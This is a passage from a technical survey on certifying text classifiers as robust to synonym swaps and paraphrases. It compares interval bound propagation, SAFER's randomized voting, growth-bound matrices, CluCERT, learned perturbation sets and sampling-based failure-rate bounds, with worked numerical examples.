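Each of these points exaggerates a single swap by a factor of δ. The region contains every sentence with up to δ swaps at different positions. A sentence with k swaps equals x₀ plus the k individual changes, which is a weighted average of the k corresponding points, each with weight 1/δ, and x₀, with weight 1 − k/δ. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the sentence lies inside the region. The argument only works if each word has one fixed vector, so it would fail for a network like BERT, in which a word's representation depends on its neighbours.

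An affine function reaches its extremes on such a region at the corners. So the program runs the first layer on all M + 1 corners, records the smallest and largest value of each output, and continues with ordinary IBP. M is the total number of alternatives across all positions, and it does not grow with δ, the number of swaps allowed. The first layer needs at most about 50 evaluations for any SST test sentence.

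In the worked example, with the original three synonyms and one allowed swap, the corners score 0.9 for "good film", 0.5 for each of the swaps to "nice" and "decent", and 1.2 for the swap to "movie". The lowest of these, 0.5, is the exact minimum. With two allowed swaps, the corner for "nice" moves to 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.1, which counts the same 0.4 drop twice. The true minimum is still 0.5, and even the box gives a tighter bound of 0.2.

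The simplex is useful when a text is long and δ is small. Suppose a sentence scores 0.9 and has 20 words, each of which can lower the score by 0.1 when replaced. If all 20 may change, the minimum is −1.1. With δ = 3, the simplex bound is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the sentence gets a certificate. If the losses differ between positions, the bound is looser, because it multiplies the largest loss by δ.

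Huang and colleagues trained a shallow CNN in four ways and tested each version on sentences from film reviews with up to three synonym swaps, few enough to check every variant. One of the four, adversarial training, adds at each step the most damaging variant that an attack program called HotFlip can find.

| Training | Unaltered text | Under HotFlip | All variants checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
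| With random synonym swaps | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Certified (IBP) | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Certified training scores only 1.9 points higher than adversarial training on the exhaustive check and 3.3 points lower on unaltered text, so the case for using it on synonym sets this small is weak. On the much larger sets of keyboard typos, the certified model scored 73.1% on the exhaustive check, compared with 25.8% for adversarial training. Random sampling and attack programs can cover a few thousand variants tolerably well, but they leave large gaps when there are a million.

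Counter-fitted vectors also have a second use with the simplex. Jia and colleagues used them only to choose the synonyms and fed ordinary GloVe vectors to the classifier. Huang and colleagues fed counter-fitted vectors to the classifier, reasoning that synonyms that lie close together span a smaller region and so lead to tighter bounds. The number of sentences they could verify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain for an ordinarily trained model with one allowed swap. Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly.

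### Proofs for BERT by random voting

Neither method from 2019 carries over easily to large language models. Huang and colleagues tested only networks with a few layers and expected the bounds to loosen with depth. In addition, BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so replacing a word with a synonym can change the number of vectors the network receives, and a fixed box per position no longer describes the set of possible inputs.

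SAFER, a method by Ye and colleagues, needs only the labels that the classifier returns for randomly altered copies of the text, so it does not analyze the network's internals. Each word w has a sampling list P(w) of up to 100 words, separate from the synonym set that the certificate covers. To make a copy, SAFER replaces every word in the text with a word drawn uniformly at random from its sampling list. Let g(x, c) be the probability that the underlying classifier gives label c to such a copy of text x. The smoothed classifier outputs the label with the largest g.

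The proof compares the copies of x with the copies of some variant x′ in the substitution set. If "highly" and "strongly" have similar sampling lists, replacing one with the other barely changes which copies can appear. For each word w, let o(w) be the share of its sampling list P(w) that also appears in a synonym's list, minimized over all synonyms of w.

1. The sampling lists of a word and its synonyms have the same size, so a sentence that can arise both as a copy of x and as a copy of x′ has the same probability in the two cases.
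2. The positions vary independently, so the share of copies that x and x′ have in common is a product over positions. It is never smaller than O = o(x₁)·o(x₂)·…·o(x_L).
3. On the common copies, the classifier's labels contribute equally to g(x, c) and g(x′, c). Only the remaining copies can cause a difference, and their share is at most 1 − O.
4. So g(x′, c) differs from g(x, c) by at most 1 − O, for every label c. In the worst case the correct label loses that much and its nearest rival gains as much.

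The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its label on the whole substitution set if the winning label's lead on the original text exceeds 2(1 − O). A program can look up the worst synonym at each position in a dictionary prepared once, before it sees any text, so the computation again grows with the sum of the set sizes. If the attacker may change only R words, O is the product over the R positions with the smallest overlap.

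Ye and colleagues prove that this is the best possible bound given only the vote shares of the top two labels. It can still be hard to meet, because a lead cannot exceed 1, so O must exceed one half. If every replaceable word had an overlap of 0.98, O would be 0.67 for a text with 20 such words, and a certificate would need a lead of 0.67. With 35 such words, O would fall to 0.49 and no lead would be large enough.

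Film reviews have far more than 35 words, so many of their words must have an overlap of exactly 1. A word's sampling list contains the 100 nearest of the words connected to it through chains of synonyms. If fewer than 100 words are connected, they all share the same list, and swapping one for another does not reduce O. Words without synonyms do not reduce O either, so only words from larger groups do.

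Longer sampling lists overlap more, but they also put stranger words into the copies. Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off with a CNN on IMDB. With lists of 20 words, the smoothed classifier labeled 88.47% of unaltered reviews correctly and was certified on 65.58%. At 100 words the figures were 88.09% and 81.16%, and at 1,000 words they were 67.54% and 65.13%, so they chose 100.

Replacing the CNN with BERT raised certified accuracy from 81.16% to 87.35%. Ye and colleagues do not say whether their BERT has 12 or 24 layers. They kept its internal weights fixed and trained only the final layer, on randomly altered reviews. IBP with a CNN reached 79.74% over the same set, which allows every word to change. All the methods did poorly on Amazon product reviews with five possible labels. SAFER with a CNN reached 24.92%, Jia and colleagues' training 14.00%, and Huang and colleagues' 12.36%.

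Because of the 5,000 samples per review, each certificate takes far more computation than one from IBP, which needs roughly two runs of the network. But the proof holds for any network, so a larger or more accurate one can replace BERT without new mathematics.

### Bounding the rate of change

A more recent line of work returns to the inside of the network and limits how fast its output can change. In July 2025, Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, introduced the Growth Bound Matrix. For a function F with several inputs and outputs, the entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on the absolute rate at which output i changes with input j, valid everywhere in the input range. If synonyms shift input j by at most dⱼ, then output i moves by at most

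Mᵢ₁d₁ + Mᵢ₂d₂ + … + Mᵢₙdₙ.

This bound follows directly from the mean value theorem. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the usual loss and all the entries of M. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes in general, without using the synonym lists.

The bound can be looser than a box because absolute values discard the sign of each rate. In the worked example the rates are 1 and −1, so both entries of M are 1. The synonyms shift the two numbers of "good" by at most 0.5 and 0.2, and those of "film" by at most 0.1 and 0.2. These shifts add up to 1.0, so the bound for the review is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. The box bound was 0.2, and the true minimum is 0.5.

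Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for one step of an LSTM, for one step of S4 (a newer type of network for long sequences) and for the convolution and pooling layers of a CNN. A proof for a whole text would also require carrying the bound through the remaining steps and layers. Bouri and Saoud use 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and a neighbour rule like that of Jia and colleagues.

Their results on IMDB are strong, but they measure accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. The CNN scored 90.2% on unaltered reviews and between 76.3% and 84.3% under three attack programs, while an IBP-trained CNN scored 81.7% and about 76%. Training was also faster, with a bidirectional LSTM taking 25 seconds per pass through the data compared with almost five minutes for IBP. The paper's introduction calls 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", but the results section reports it as the CNN's accuracy under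 one of the attacks. *S-GBT* (2026) mislabels a figure in the same way. Jia and colleagues found that certified accuracy for IBP-trained networks of this kind is only slightly below their accuracy under attack. That certified figure is a reason to trust the networks that a good score under attack does not provide.

The largest model in the study is the 12-layer version of BERT, which produces 768 numbers per word piece. It kept 90.6% accuracy on 500 reviews against TextFooler, an attack program that reduced undefended BERT to 10.3%. A synonym list does not limit the shifts dⱼ in this model, because replacing one word changes the vectors of all the others.

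In the same comparison, BERT with SAFER gets 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler, no better than undefended BERT and far below SAFER's 87.35% certified accuracy. Both numbers can be right, because TextFooler picks synonyms under different limits and a certificate covers only the synonyms in its lists. The two teams may also have trained the model and run the voting differently.

### Certifying a model behind an interface

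Companies often offer large language models only through an interface that returns text, which rules out IBP and growth bounds but not voting. *CluCERT* (December 2025) used voting to certify ChatGPT-3.5 without access to its weights. The paper does not state the model's size, and the model was several generations old when the paper appeared.

The procedure uses a language model to rank the words of the input by importance and keeps only a fixed number of them. It then makes 1,000 altered copies of the shortened text. Each copy keeps s of the n words, chosen at random, and replaces the others with synonyms from WordNet and from neighbouring word vectors. The procedure groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, classifies each copy in it with ChatGPT-3.5, and takes a vote over the resulting labels.

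The perturbation set contains every text that differs from the shortened input in at most d words, whatever the new words are. Unlike a substitution set, it has no word lists and includes antonyms as well as synonyms. The proof uses the probability that all the altered words are among the replaced ones, which is C(n−d, s)/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Let Δ be 1 minus this probability. A certificate for d words requires the winning label's lead to exceed 2γΔ, where γ is a factor between 0 and 1.

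For a text of ten words with three left in place, Δ is 0.3 for one altered word, so with γ = 1 the lead must exceed 0.6. For two altered words Δ is 0.53, and no lead can be large enough with γ = 1. If γ were 0.8, a lead of 0.86 would suffice for two altered words. The number of words the certificate covers therefore depends on γ, which depends on the independence assumption mentioned in the first section.

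*CluCERT* certified an average of 1.58 altered words for short film-review sentences and 3.51 for news items, on 2,000 examples of each at a stated error risk of 5%. An earlier method that blanks words out without replacing them reached 1.24 and 2.78 with the same model and shortening step. A second method, which fills the blanks with a language model, reached 1.38 and 3.08, and CluCERT ran about 6.8 times as fast as this method.

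These guarantees are weaker than SAFER's in ways the averages do not reflect. For example, the certificate counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, and a single edit there could change which words the language model keeps when shortening it.

A second weakness is that the proof assumes two texts produce identical copies if they agree on all the words left in place. This would be true if the replacements depended only on those words. But the method replaces a word with its own synonyms, and an altered word has different synonyms from the original. The copies can therefore differ even when every altered word is replaced, so agreement on the remaining words does not guarantee the same votes. SAFER has the same problem and handles it by measuring how much the sampling lists overlap, but the CluCERT bound has no such term.

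## How a paraphrase generator defines a set

Substitution sets contain only sentences with the original's structure, and nobody can list by hand all the other ways to reword a review. Image researchers had a similar problem, because a formula can describe every rotation of a photograph but not the effects of fog or evening light. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) collected examples of such effects, trained a neural network to imitate them, and defined the perturbation set as the network's outputs.

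### Learning a set from pairs of images

The training data are pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x, such as the same photograph in fog. The finished generator g takes an image x and a latent code z, a vector of numbers that determines the alteration. The perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

where ‖z‖ is the length of the vector z. The allowed codes form a ball of radius ε, and the set contains every image that the generator makes from them.

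The generator is one part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks:

- The encoder takes both images of a pair and outputs a range of codes for the change, as a mean and a spread for each number in z.
- The prior network outputs a range of codes from x alone.
- The decoder, which later serves as g, takes x and a code from the encoder's range and outputs an image that should match x̃.

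Training rewards a close match and penalises the encoder's range for differing from the prior network's. The penalty matters because x̃ is unavailable when the set is used, so useful codes have to lie within the prior network's range. Wong and Kolter measure each code by its distance from the prior network's mean, in units of the prior network's spread, so the same ball works for every image.

To choose the radius, they ran the encoder on held-out pairs and took the largest distance, because they preferred a set that was too large to one that understated what an attacker can do. One of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 12 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The radius was 28, although half of the corrupted images had codes within 3.9 of the centre.

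### Measuring the fit

A learned set is not guaranteed to contain the right images, so Wong and Kolter defined two properties to test, each for a single pair (x, x̃).

- **Necessary subset** (deterministic): some member x′ of S(x) satisfies d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ, where d is a distance such as the mean squared difference between pixels.
- **Sufficient likelihood** (probabilistic): if one draws codes at random from the ball, and treats each output as the centre of a probability distribution over images, the average probability of x̃ is at least δ.

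The necessary subset property requires only one good code, so it suits a set meant for worst-case attacks. Sufficient likelihood requires typical codes to be good, so it suits a set that supplies extra training examples. On CIFAR-10, the closest member of the set differed from the real corrupted image by 0.005 on average, and a random member differed by 0.029.

Wong and Kolter prove that training a CVAE well enough produces both properties. For the necessary subset property, suppose the decoder's error, averaged over the encoder's codes for a pair, is e, and a ball around the encoder's mean holds 90% of those codes by probability. Then some code in the ball has an error of at most e/0.9, because otherwise the ball alone would push the average above e. The penalty keeps the encoder's range close to the prior network's, so this code also lies within a limited distance of the prior network's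 mean. The theorem applies only to pairs on which training reached the assumed accuracy, which is why the measurements on unseen images matter.

Neither property limits the worst member of the set. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike. If the spike has height 100 and a base of 0.0002, the average error is below 0.01, but the set contains a member with an error of 100. In their view, a set is not faulty just because it has distant members, since a set of rotated digits always has members far from any one rotated digit. A search on CIFAR-10 found members that differed from the real corrupted image by 0.17.

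### What they certified

Wong and Kolter applied randomized smoothing to the latent code. They added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to it and let the classifier vote on the decoded images. If p is a lower confidence limit on the winning label's vote share, the vote stays the same for every shift of the code up to

r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Wong and Kolter drew 10,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk of a false certificate. Even a unanimous vote then gives p ≈ 0.9993 and a radius of about 3.2σ, so a small σ cannot certify a large ball.

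They report CIFAR-10 results at three radii, which contain the codes of 25%, 50% and 75% of the corrupted images.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on corrupted images | Certified, radius 2.7 | Certified, radius 3.9 | Certified, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% equals that model's accuracy on clean images, so it may be a copying error. The best result at the median radius is 39.4%, and at radius 10.2 no image has a certificate. By contrast, a model that Wong and Kolter trained on attack examples kept 55.6% accuracy against an attack at that radius. They suspect that the noise needed for such a large radius pushes the codes towards the edge of the set.

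The corruptions lie at different distances from the centre, so even a small radius has a practical meaning. A ball of radius 5 contains all the examples of defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, snow and frost.

The second experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at each pixel. At the radius that contains half of the lighting changes, 12.4% of pixels were certifiably correct, compared with 30.7% accuracy under lighting changes without a certificate.

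### Three definitions for text

For text, "the set that the generator defines" can mean at least three different things.

- A **latent ball** is {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}, as above, except that g outputs a sentence.
- A **probability threshold** gives {x′ : p(x′ | x) > τ}, where p(x′ | x) is the probability that the generator turns x into x′.
- A **sampled list** is {x₁, …, x_N}, the results of running the generator N times on x. A filter may then remove any xᵢ that a person or a program judges to differ in meaning from x.

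Each definition has to include x explicitly, because a generator trained to reword sentences may never return its input. The same generator can produce very different sets under different definitions, and each definition depends on different settings.

### Latent balls when the output is words

In a text autoencoder, an encoder compresses a sentence into a vector, and a decoder writes a sentence from that vector, one word at a time. At each step, the decoder scores every word in its vocabulary and outputs one. The scores change smoothly with the vector, but the output changes in jumps because it is a single word.

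Suppose z is a single number, and the scores for the second word of "I highly recommend it" are 2 for "highly", 1.5 + z for "strongly" and 0.6 + 1.6z for "hardly". If the decoder always writes the word with the highest score, it writes "highly" for z up to 0.5, "strongly" between 0.5 and 1.5, and "hardly" above 1.5. A ball of radius 0.4 around z = 0 therefore contains only the original review. Balls of radius 1 and 1.4 both add only "I strongly recommend it", and a ball of radius 1.6 also contains "I hardly recommend it". With an image generator, the picture would change gradually as z increased.

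The effect is larger at the start of a sentence, because each word the decoder writes becomes input for the next step. If a tiny change in z turns the first word from "I" into "Do", the decoder continues from "Do" and may end with "Do yourself a favour and see this film". Unlike in a substitution set, the words at different positions therefore don't vary independently. The ball can contain both reviews without containing "I yourself recommend it".

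Wong and Kolter's notion of a close approximation is also much less useful for text. An image that nearly matches the foggy photograph is almost as good as the photograph itself, but "I hardly recommend it" differs from "I strongly recommend it" by only one word and means nearly the opposite. The necessary subset property therefore has to require the exact sentence.

The paper's averaging argument also works for text, though the paper does not apply it there. The loss −log p(x̃ | z, x) replaces the squared error, and because it is never negative, the ball still contains a code that gives the real paraphrase x̃ a low loss. But a decoder that always writes the most probable next word is guaranteed to output x̃ only if the whole sentence has a probability above one half. For the eight words of "Do yourself a favour and see this film", that means about 92% per word if all are equally probable.

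The training penalty can also reduce the ball to one sentence, whatever its radius. A text decoder can often predict the next word well from x and the words it has already written. If it does so without using z, the encoder can copy the prior network's range and the penalty falls to zero.

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer and colleagues use a target sentence structure instead of a continuous code. Their network takes a sentence and a target structure and writes a paraphrase with that structure. With a fixed list of structures and a fixed decoding rule, it produces a finite set with one sentence per structure.

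Another way to avoid the jumps is to perturb the model's internal representations and never decode them back into words. *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024) adds noise inside a layer of a language model and trains the noise so that the layer's outputs match their distribution over real paraphrases. The method was designed to teach models new facts, not to certify robustness. A ball of such noise would vary smoothly, but it would bring back the embedding gap.

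A well-defined latent ball requires fixed network weights, a fixed radius and a fixed decoding rule, including the maximum length. If the decoder samples words at random instead of taking the highest-scoring ones, the same z can produce different sentences, so the random seed must also be fixed.

### Sentences above a probability threshold

A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word, given the words before it. Here the probability limit applies to the whole sentence, whereas Jia and colleagues' language-model filter applied one to a single replacement at a time.

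Suppose a generator assigns these invented probabilities to rewrites of "I highly recommend it": 0.04 to "I strongly recommend it", 0.00001 to "I hardly recommend it" and 0.000001 to "Do yourself a favour and see this film". With τ = 0.001, the set contains only the first. To admit the full rewording, τ has to fall below 0.000001, which also admits "I hardly recommend it". Even a good generator could plausibly rank the full rewording last, because the probability of a longer sentence is a product of more terms and the total is split among a great many alternatives.

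The probabilities add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ sentences can exceed the threshold, and the set is finite. For τ = 0.0000005, it has fewer than two million members. Using the average probability per word instead would penalize long sentences less, but the 1/τ limit would no longer hold.

A definition based on a probability threshold must specify the model's weights, the exact prompt and the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If two words have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, which can move a sentence across the threshold. The definition must also specify how the text is split into pieces, because some sentences can be split in several ways, each with its own probability. It doesn't need a seed or a sample size.

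### Lists from language models

Recent studies usually ask a general-purpose language model for rewordings and keep a list of the results. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe chatbot answers. They prompted a small open model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to "Rephrase the following sentence while preserving its original meaning and tone". The same model then judged which candidates kept the meaning.

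On a benchmark of sentence pairs, more than 90% of the pairs that the judge rated as highly similar really were. Using the same model to write and judge paraphrases is still a risk, because whatever leads it to write a faulty paraphrase may also lead it to accept one. As a control, Pinneri and Louizos added two hand-checked sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases written by people.

An instruction-following model has no latent code of the kind Wong and Kolter used. Its output varies through random sampling, and the seed that controls the sampling is only a label. Seeds 41 and 42 are no more likely to give similar sentences than seeds 41 and 9,000, so a "ball" of seeds would be no more meaningful than an arbitrary set of them.

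The sentences in a list depend partly on chance. With the invented probabilities above, "I strongly recommend it" has a 34% chance of appearing in ten independent draws and a 98% chance in a hundred. "Do yourself a favour and see this film" has a 0.01% chance of appearing in a hundred draws, although other full rewordings may well appear. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word, so further draws should add no new sentences.

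A model can also write a list of paraphrases in a single response instead of drawing each one independently. *When is Routing Meaningful* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write ten rewrites of each query in one response and kept five different ones, because the model sometimes repeats itself. The prompt can also control how far the rewrites move from the original. *Compared to What* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to change only a certain share of the text.

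A list does not have to consist of paraphrases. *Double Perturbation* (2021) uses a masked language model to build a list of texts that differ from the original by up to a fixed number of changes, and does not require them to keep its meaning. So the prompt and the filter are part of the definition of a paraphrase set. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, explicitly lists the judgement that two texts are paraphrases among the assumptions of a proof.

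| What to fix | Latent ball | Probability threshold | Sampled list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and any prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| Decoding rule | yes | no | yes |
| Temperature | only with random decoding | yes | yes |
| Random seed | only with random decoding | no | yes |
| Sample size | no | no | yes |
| Numerical limit | radius ε | threshold τ | none |
| Filter, with its own model and prompt | if used | if used | if used |

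### Getting the same set twice

A paraphrase generator may produce different sets even when every setting in the table is fixed. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software library that alters test questions for language models. Its rule-based edits, such as typos and changed spacing, depend only on the text, the settings and the seed, and gave identical results in 20 repeats with each of five seeds. The library also offers 16 rewrites that call a language model, including paraphrases, but Tran excludes these from the promise of repeatable output.

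Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces much of the nondeterminism to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so one user's result can depend on how busy the server is.

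According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a commentary on this work, 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under those conditions, the paraphrase of a one-line review would probably be the same each time, but the paraphrase of a long review might not.

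Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times on the same questions, in batches of 2 to 16. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by 5 points. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where several words are plausible. Such changes can move a sentence into or out of a threshold set. For example, a sentence with a probability of 0.000102 is inside a set with τ = 0.0001, but if the probability of one of its words falls from 50% to 48%, the sentence's probability drops to about 0.000098 and it leaves the set.

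A fixed seed does not solve the rounding problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random draws, while fixing the rounding requires software whose results do not depend on batch size. Such software exists, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a version that also accepts a seed for each request.

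Another difficulty is that companies can change the models they host without notice. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends archiving the raw outputs as well as the settings. When the set is a sampled list, the archive is enough to fix it, because anyone can read the saved sentences even after the generator is gone, but each new review needs its own list.

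## What can be proved over a paraphrase set

A saved list of paraphrases is the easiest paraphrase set to certify, because a program can run the classifier on every sentence in it. Sets defined by latent balls or probability thresholds also include sentences that nobody has listed. To cover those, researchers have to bound the generator, draw a random sample, or replace the sentences with a region of vectors, and these methods give quite different guarantees.

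### Checking every sentence on a list

Suppose a generator has written 1,000 rewordings of "I highly recommend it" and the classifier labels all of them positive. This fully proves that the classifier is robust on those 1,000 sentences. The proof takes 1,000 classifications, compared with the 5,000 that SAFER uses for one review, and needs no access to the classifier's weights. It does not cover any other rewording, however small the difference. A lookup table that stored "positive" next to each listed sentence would have the same guarantee.

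Koomullil built certificates over lists of this kind for 209 questions, each with 25 paraphrases from OpenAI's GPT-5. The certificates put an upper bound on how far any listed paraphrase moves the vector that a search system computes for the question. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms the calculation. It remains an assumption that the 25 paraphrases mean the same as the question.

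A probability threshold also defines a finite set, and in principle a program can list all of it. A sentence's probability is a product of word probabilities, so it can only fall as the sentence grows. The program starts with every possible first word, drops each beginning whose probability is not above the threshold τ, extends the rest with every possible next word, and repeats. At any length, fewer than 1/τ beginnings remain. With τ = 0.001 and at most 20 words, the generator runs fewer than 20,000 times, and the classifier labels fewer than 1,000 sentences.

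The result is a deterministic certificate for the whole set, as long as the generator's probabilities stay fixed. But the set is small. Admitting a full rewording would mean lowering the threshold to below one in a million in the previous section's example, which could require some 20 million runs of the generator for a single one-line review.

### Bounding the generator and the classifier together

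A latent ball contains infinitely many codes, so a program can't try them all. One could instead treat the decoder and the classifier as a single network and propagate intervals from the code to the final scores, as IBP does for boxes of synonyms. A decoder that writes one word at a time interrupts this calculation each time it chooses a word.

In the earlier example, the scores for the second word are 2 for "highly", 1.5 + z for "strongly" and 0.6 + 1.6z for "hardly". In a ball of radius 1, the score of "strongly" lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and that of "hardly" between −1 and 2.2. Intervals can rule out a word only if its upper limit is below another word's lower limit. The highest lower limit is 2, so all three words remain possible, although "hardly" never has the highest score in this ball. A tighter method could rule out "hardly" by comparing the formulas directly, since "strongly" beats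 "hardly" whenever z is below 1.5. That still leaves "highly" and "strongly", and the scores for the next word depend on which of them the decoder has written.

When two words are possible at a position, the verifier can follow each one separately or draw a box around both word vectors and continue with the box. If it follows them separately, two candidates at each of 20 positions give 2²⁰ word sequences, about a million, and it has to bound the rest of the calculation for each. If it uses the box, it loses track of which codes lead to which word, so the next scores get wider intervals and more words become possible at the next position. After a few words, the method would probably have to allow almost any word, including "hardly". Substitution sets avoid this because their lists are fixed in advance.

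Model size is a further obstacle. According to Casadio and colleagues, αβ-CROWN, one of the strongest current verifiers, can handle some image networks with about 10 million parameters. Vicuna-13b, the chatbot they use to write paraphrases, has 13 billion. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that, for language models in general, this kind of verification does not scale, its bounds become too loose, and it needs weights that companies keep private.

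A single-query search of preprints in late 2026 found no deterministic certificate over the latent space of a neural text paraphraser, which is weak evidence that none exists. The closest match was an attack called *SPARTA* (2025). *SPARTA* encodes a text query with SONAR, a billion-parameter autoencoder, samples vectors around the encoding, and searches for those that decode into paraphrases on which another model performs badly. This kind of search can find a harmful sentence near the original, but it cannot prove that there isn't one.

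### Sampling paraphrases and bounding the failure rate

A much easier question is how often the classifier fails on a random paraphrase. Let q be the probability that the generator produces a rewording that the classifier gets wrong. The chance of 1,000 correct answers in 1,000 independent draws is then (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is just under 5% for q = 0.3%. So if all 1,000 answers are correct, one can state with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.3%. For N correct answers out of N, the limit is

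1 − 0.05^(1/N),

or roughly 3/N. If some answers are wrong, the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934, gives the corresponding limit. It finds the lowest success rate at which a result this good would still have a 5% chance of occurring.

When the sample is small, a single failure noticeably lowers the certified success rate. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses the method to certify how reliably language models follow events in long random inputs. With 299 correct answers out of 299, the success rate is at least 99.003%. With 298 out of 299, the lower bound drops to 98.4%, and a test that allows one failure needs 473 draws to certify 99%.

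Researchers ordinarily have to fix the number of draws in advance, because otherwise they could stop at a lucky moment. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) proves a bound for a distribution of paraphrases that holds at every sample size at once. After t correct answers in a row, the success rate is at least η^(1/t), where η is the accepted risk of error. For η = 0.05 and t = 1,000, this is again 99.7%. The formula gives zero after the first wrong answer, but the earlier bounds stay valid because the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

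Chaudhary and colleagues use the same statistics for much broader sets of inputs. Their programming language lets a user define a distribution of prompts. A program then draws independent samples from it and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. With 95% confidence, they found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one distribution of adversarial prompts. They list earlier certificates of this type for fairness, reading comprehension, harmful conversations and choice of tools. They call sampling the only formal method they know of for certifying language model systems, although they also combine it with Beaver, a deterministic verifier that handles one prompt at a time.

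All these bounds apply to a randomly drawn paraphrase. Suppose the classifier mislabels only one rewording, "Do yourself a favour and see this film", and the generator produces it once in a million draws. A sample of 1,000 will miss it 99.9% of the time, and the 0.3% limit on the error rate will be correct, but anyone who types that sentence will always get the wrong label. A tester would need about three million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

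An attacker can also exploit a failure rate near the limit just by requesting many rewordings. If q is 0.3%, someone who asks the same generator for 100 rewordings has a 26% chance of getting at least one that fools the classifier. The definition in the first section requires the prediction to stay the same on every text in the set, so a sampling bound is not a robustness certificate by that definition. SAFER also samples, but only to estimate vote shares.

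A sample without failures does not show whether any exist. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful answers, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the probability of harm is zero. Similarly, 1,000 correct answers could come from a classifier that never fails or from one that fails on average once in 400 draws.

The calculation also requires independent draws, which ten paraphrases from a single model response are not, because each one depends on those written before it. Someone has to confirm that the original label is still correct for every sampled paraphrase. The 95% confidence applies to one original text. For 95% confidence that a 0.3% limit holds for 1,000 reviews at once, a simple correction divides the 5% risk by 1,000, which raises the number of draws per review from 1,000 to about 3,300.

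### Voting over random paraphrases

SAFER's voting scheme could also use a paraphrase generator in place of synonym lists, with the classifier voting on many rewordings of the incoming text. Estimating the vote shares is straightforward, but a certificate also needs the overlap O between the possible rewordings of the original and those of each variant, since the winning lead has to exceed 2(1 − O). SAFER computes O from its lists, and *CluCERT* has a formula based on the number of words it leaves in place. A paraphrase generator has no such formula. If its probabilities are available, the overlap for two given sentences can be estimated by sampling, but the certificate has to hold for variants that nobody has tried. A lead of 0.8 would protect every sentence whose rewordings overlap with the original's by more than 60%. Nobody can tell by reading a sentence whether it meets that condition,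 and "I hardly recommend it" might meet it. Adding the noise to a latent code, as Wong and Kolter did for images, gives a radius in code space, which is no easier to translate into sentences.

### Boxes around sentence vectors

Casadio and colleagues get a deterministic proof by keeping the generator out of the proof. In the January 2025 version of their paper, a generator supplies example variants of each sentence, and the proof covers a region of vectors around those examples.

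1. **Generate variants.** Rules insert, delete, replace, swap or repeat single letters. Other rules delete, repeat or reorder words, add a negation, or change a verb's tense or number. For whole-sentence changes, they use either Polyjuice, a version of the language model GPT-2 that rewrites sentences, or Vicuna-13b with the prompt to rephrase a sentence five times.
2. **Encode them.** Sentence-BERT, an encoder with 22 million parameters, turns each sentence into a single vector. The classifier takes 30 numbers per sentence.
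3. **Draw a box.** For each of the 30 coordinates, the program takes the lowest and highest value among the original and its variants. The result is a hyper-rectangle, the same shape that IBP uses for synonyms, but around vectors of whole sentences.
4. **Verify a small network.** The classifier that reads these vectors has two layers, with 128 and 2 units. A verifier tries to prove that it gives the right label to every vector in the box.

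The encoder stays frozen, and the proof does not need to analyse it. If the network gives label c to every vector in the box B, then it gives label c to every sentence x′ whose vector E(x′) is in B. Such a sentence can have any structure and any number of changed words. A program can test whether a new sentence belongs to the set by encoding it and comparing 30 numbers with their limits.

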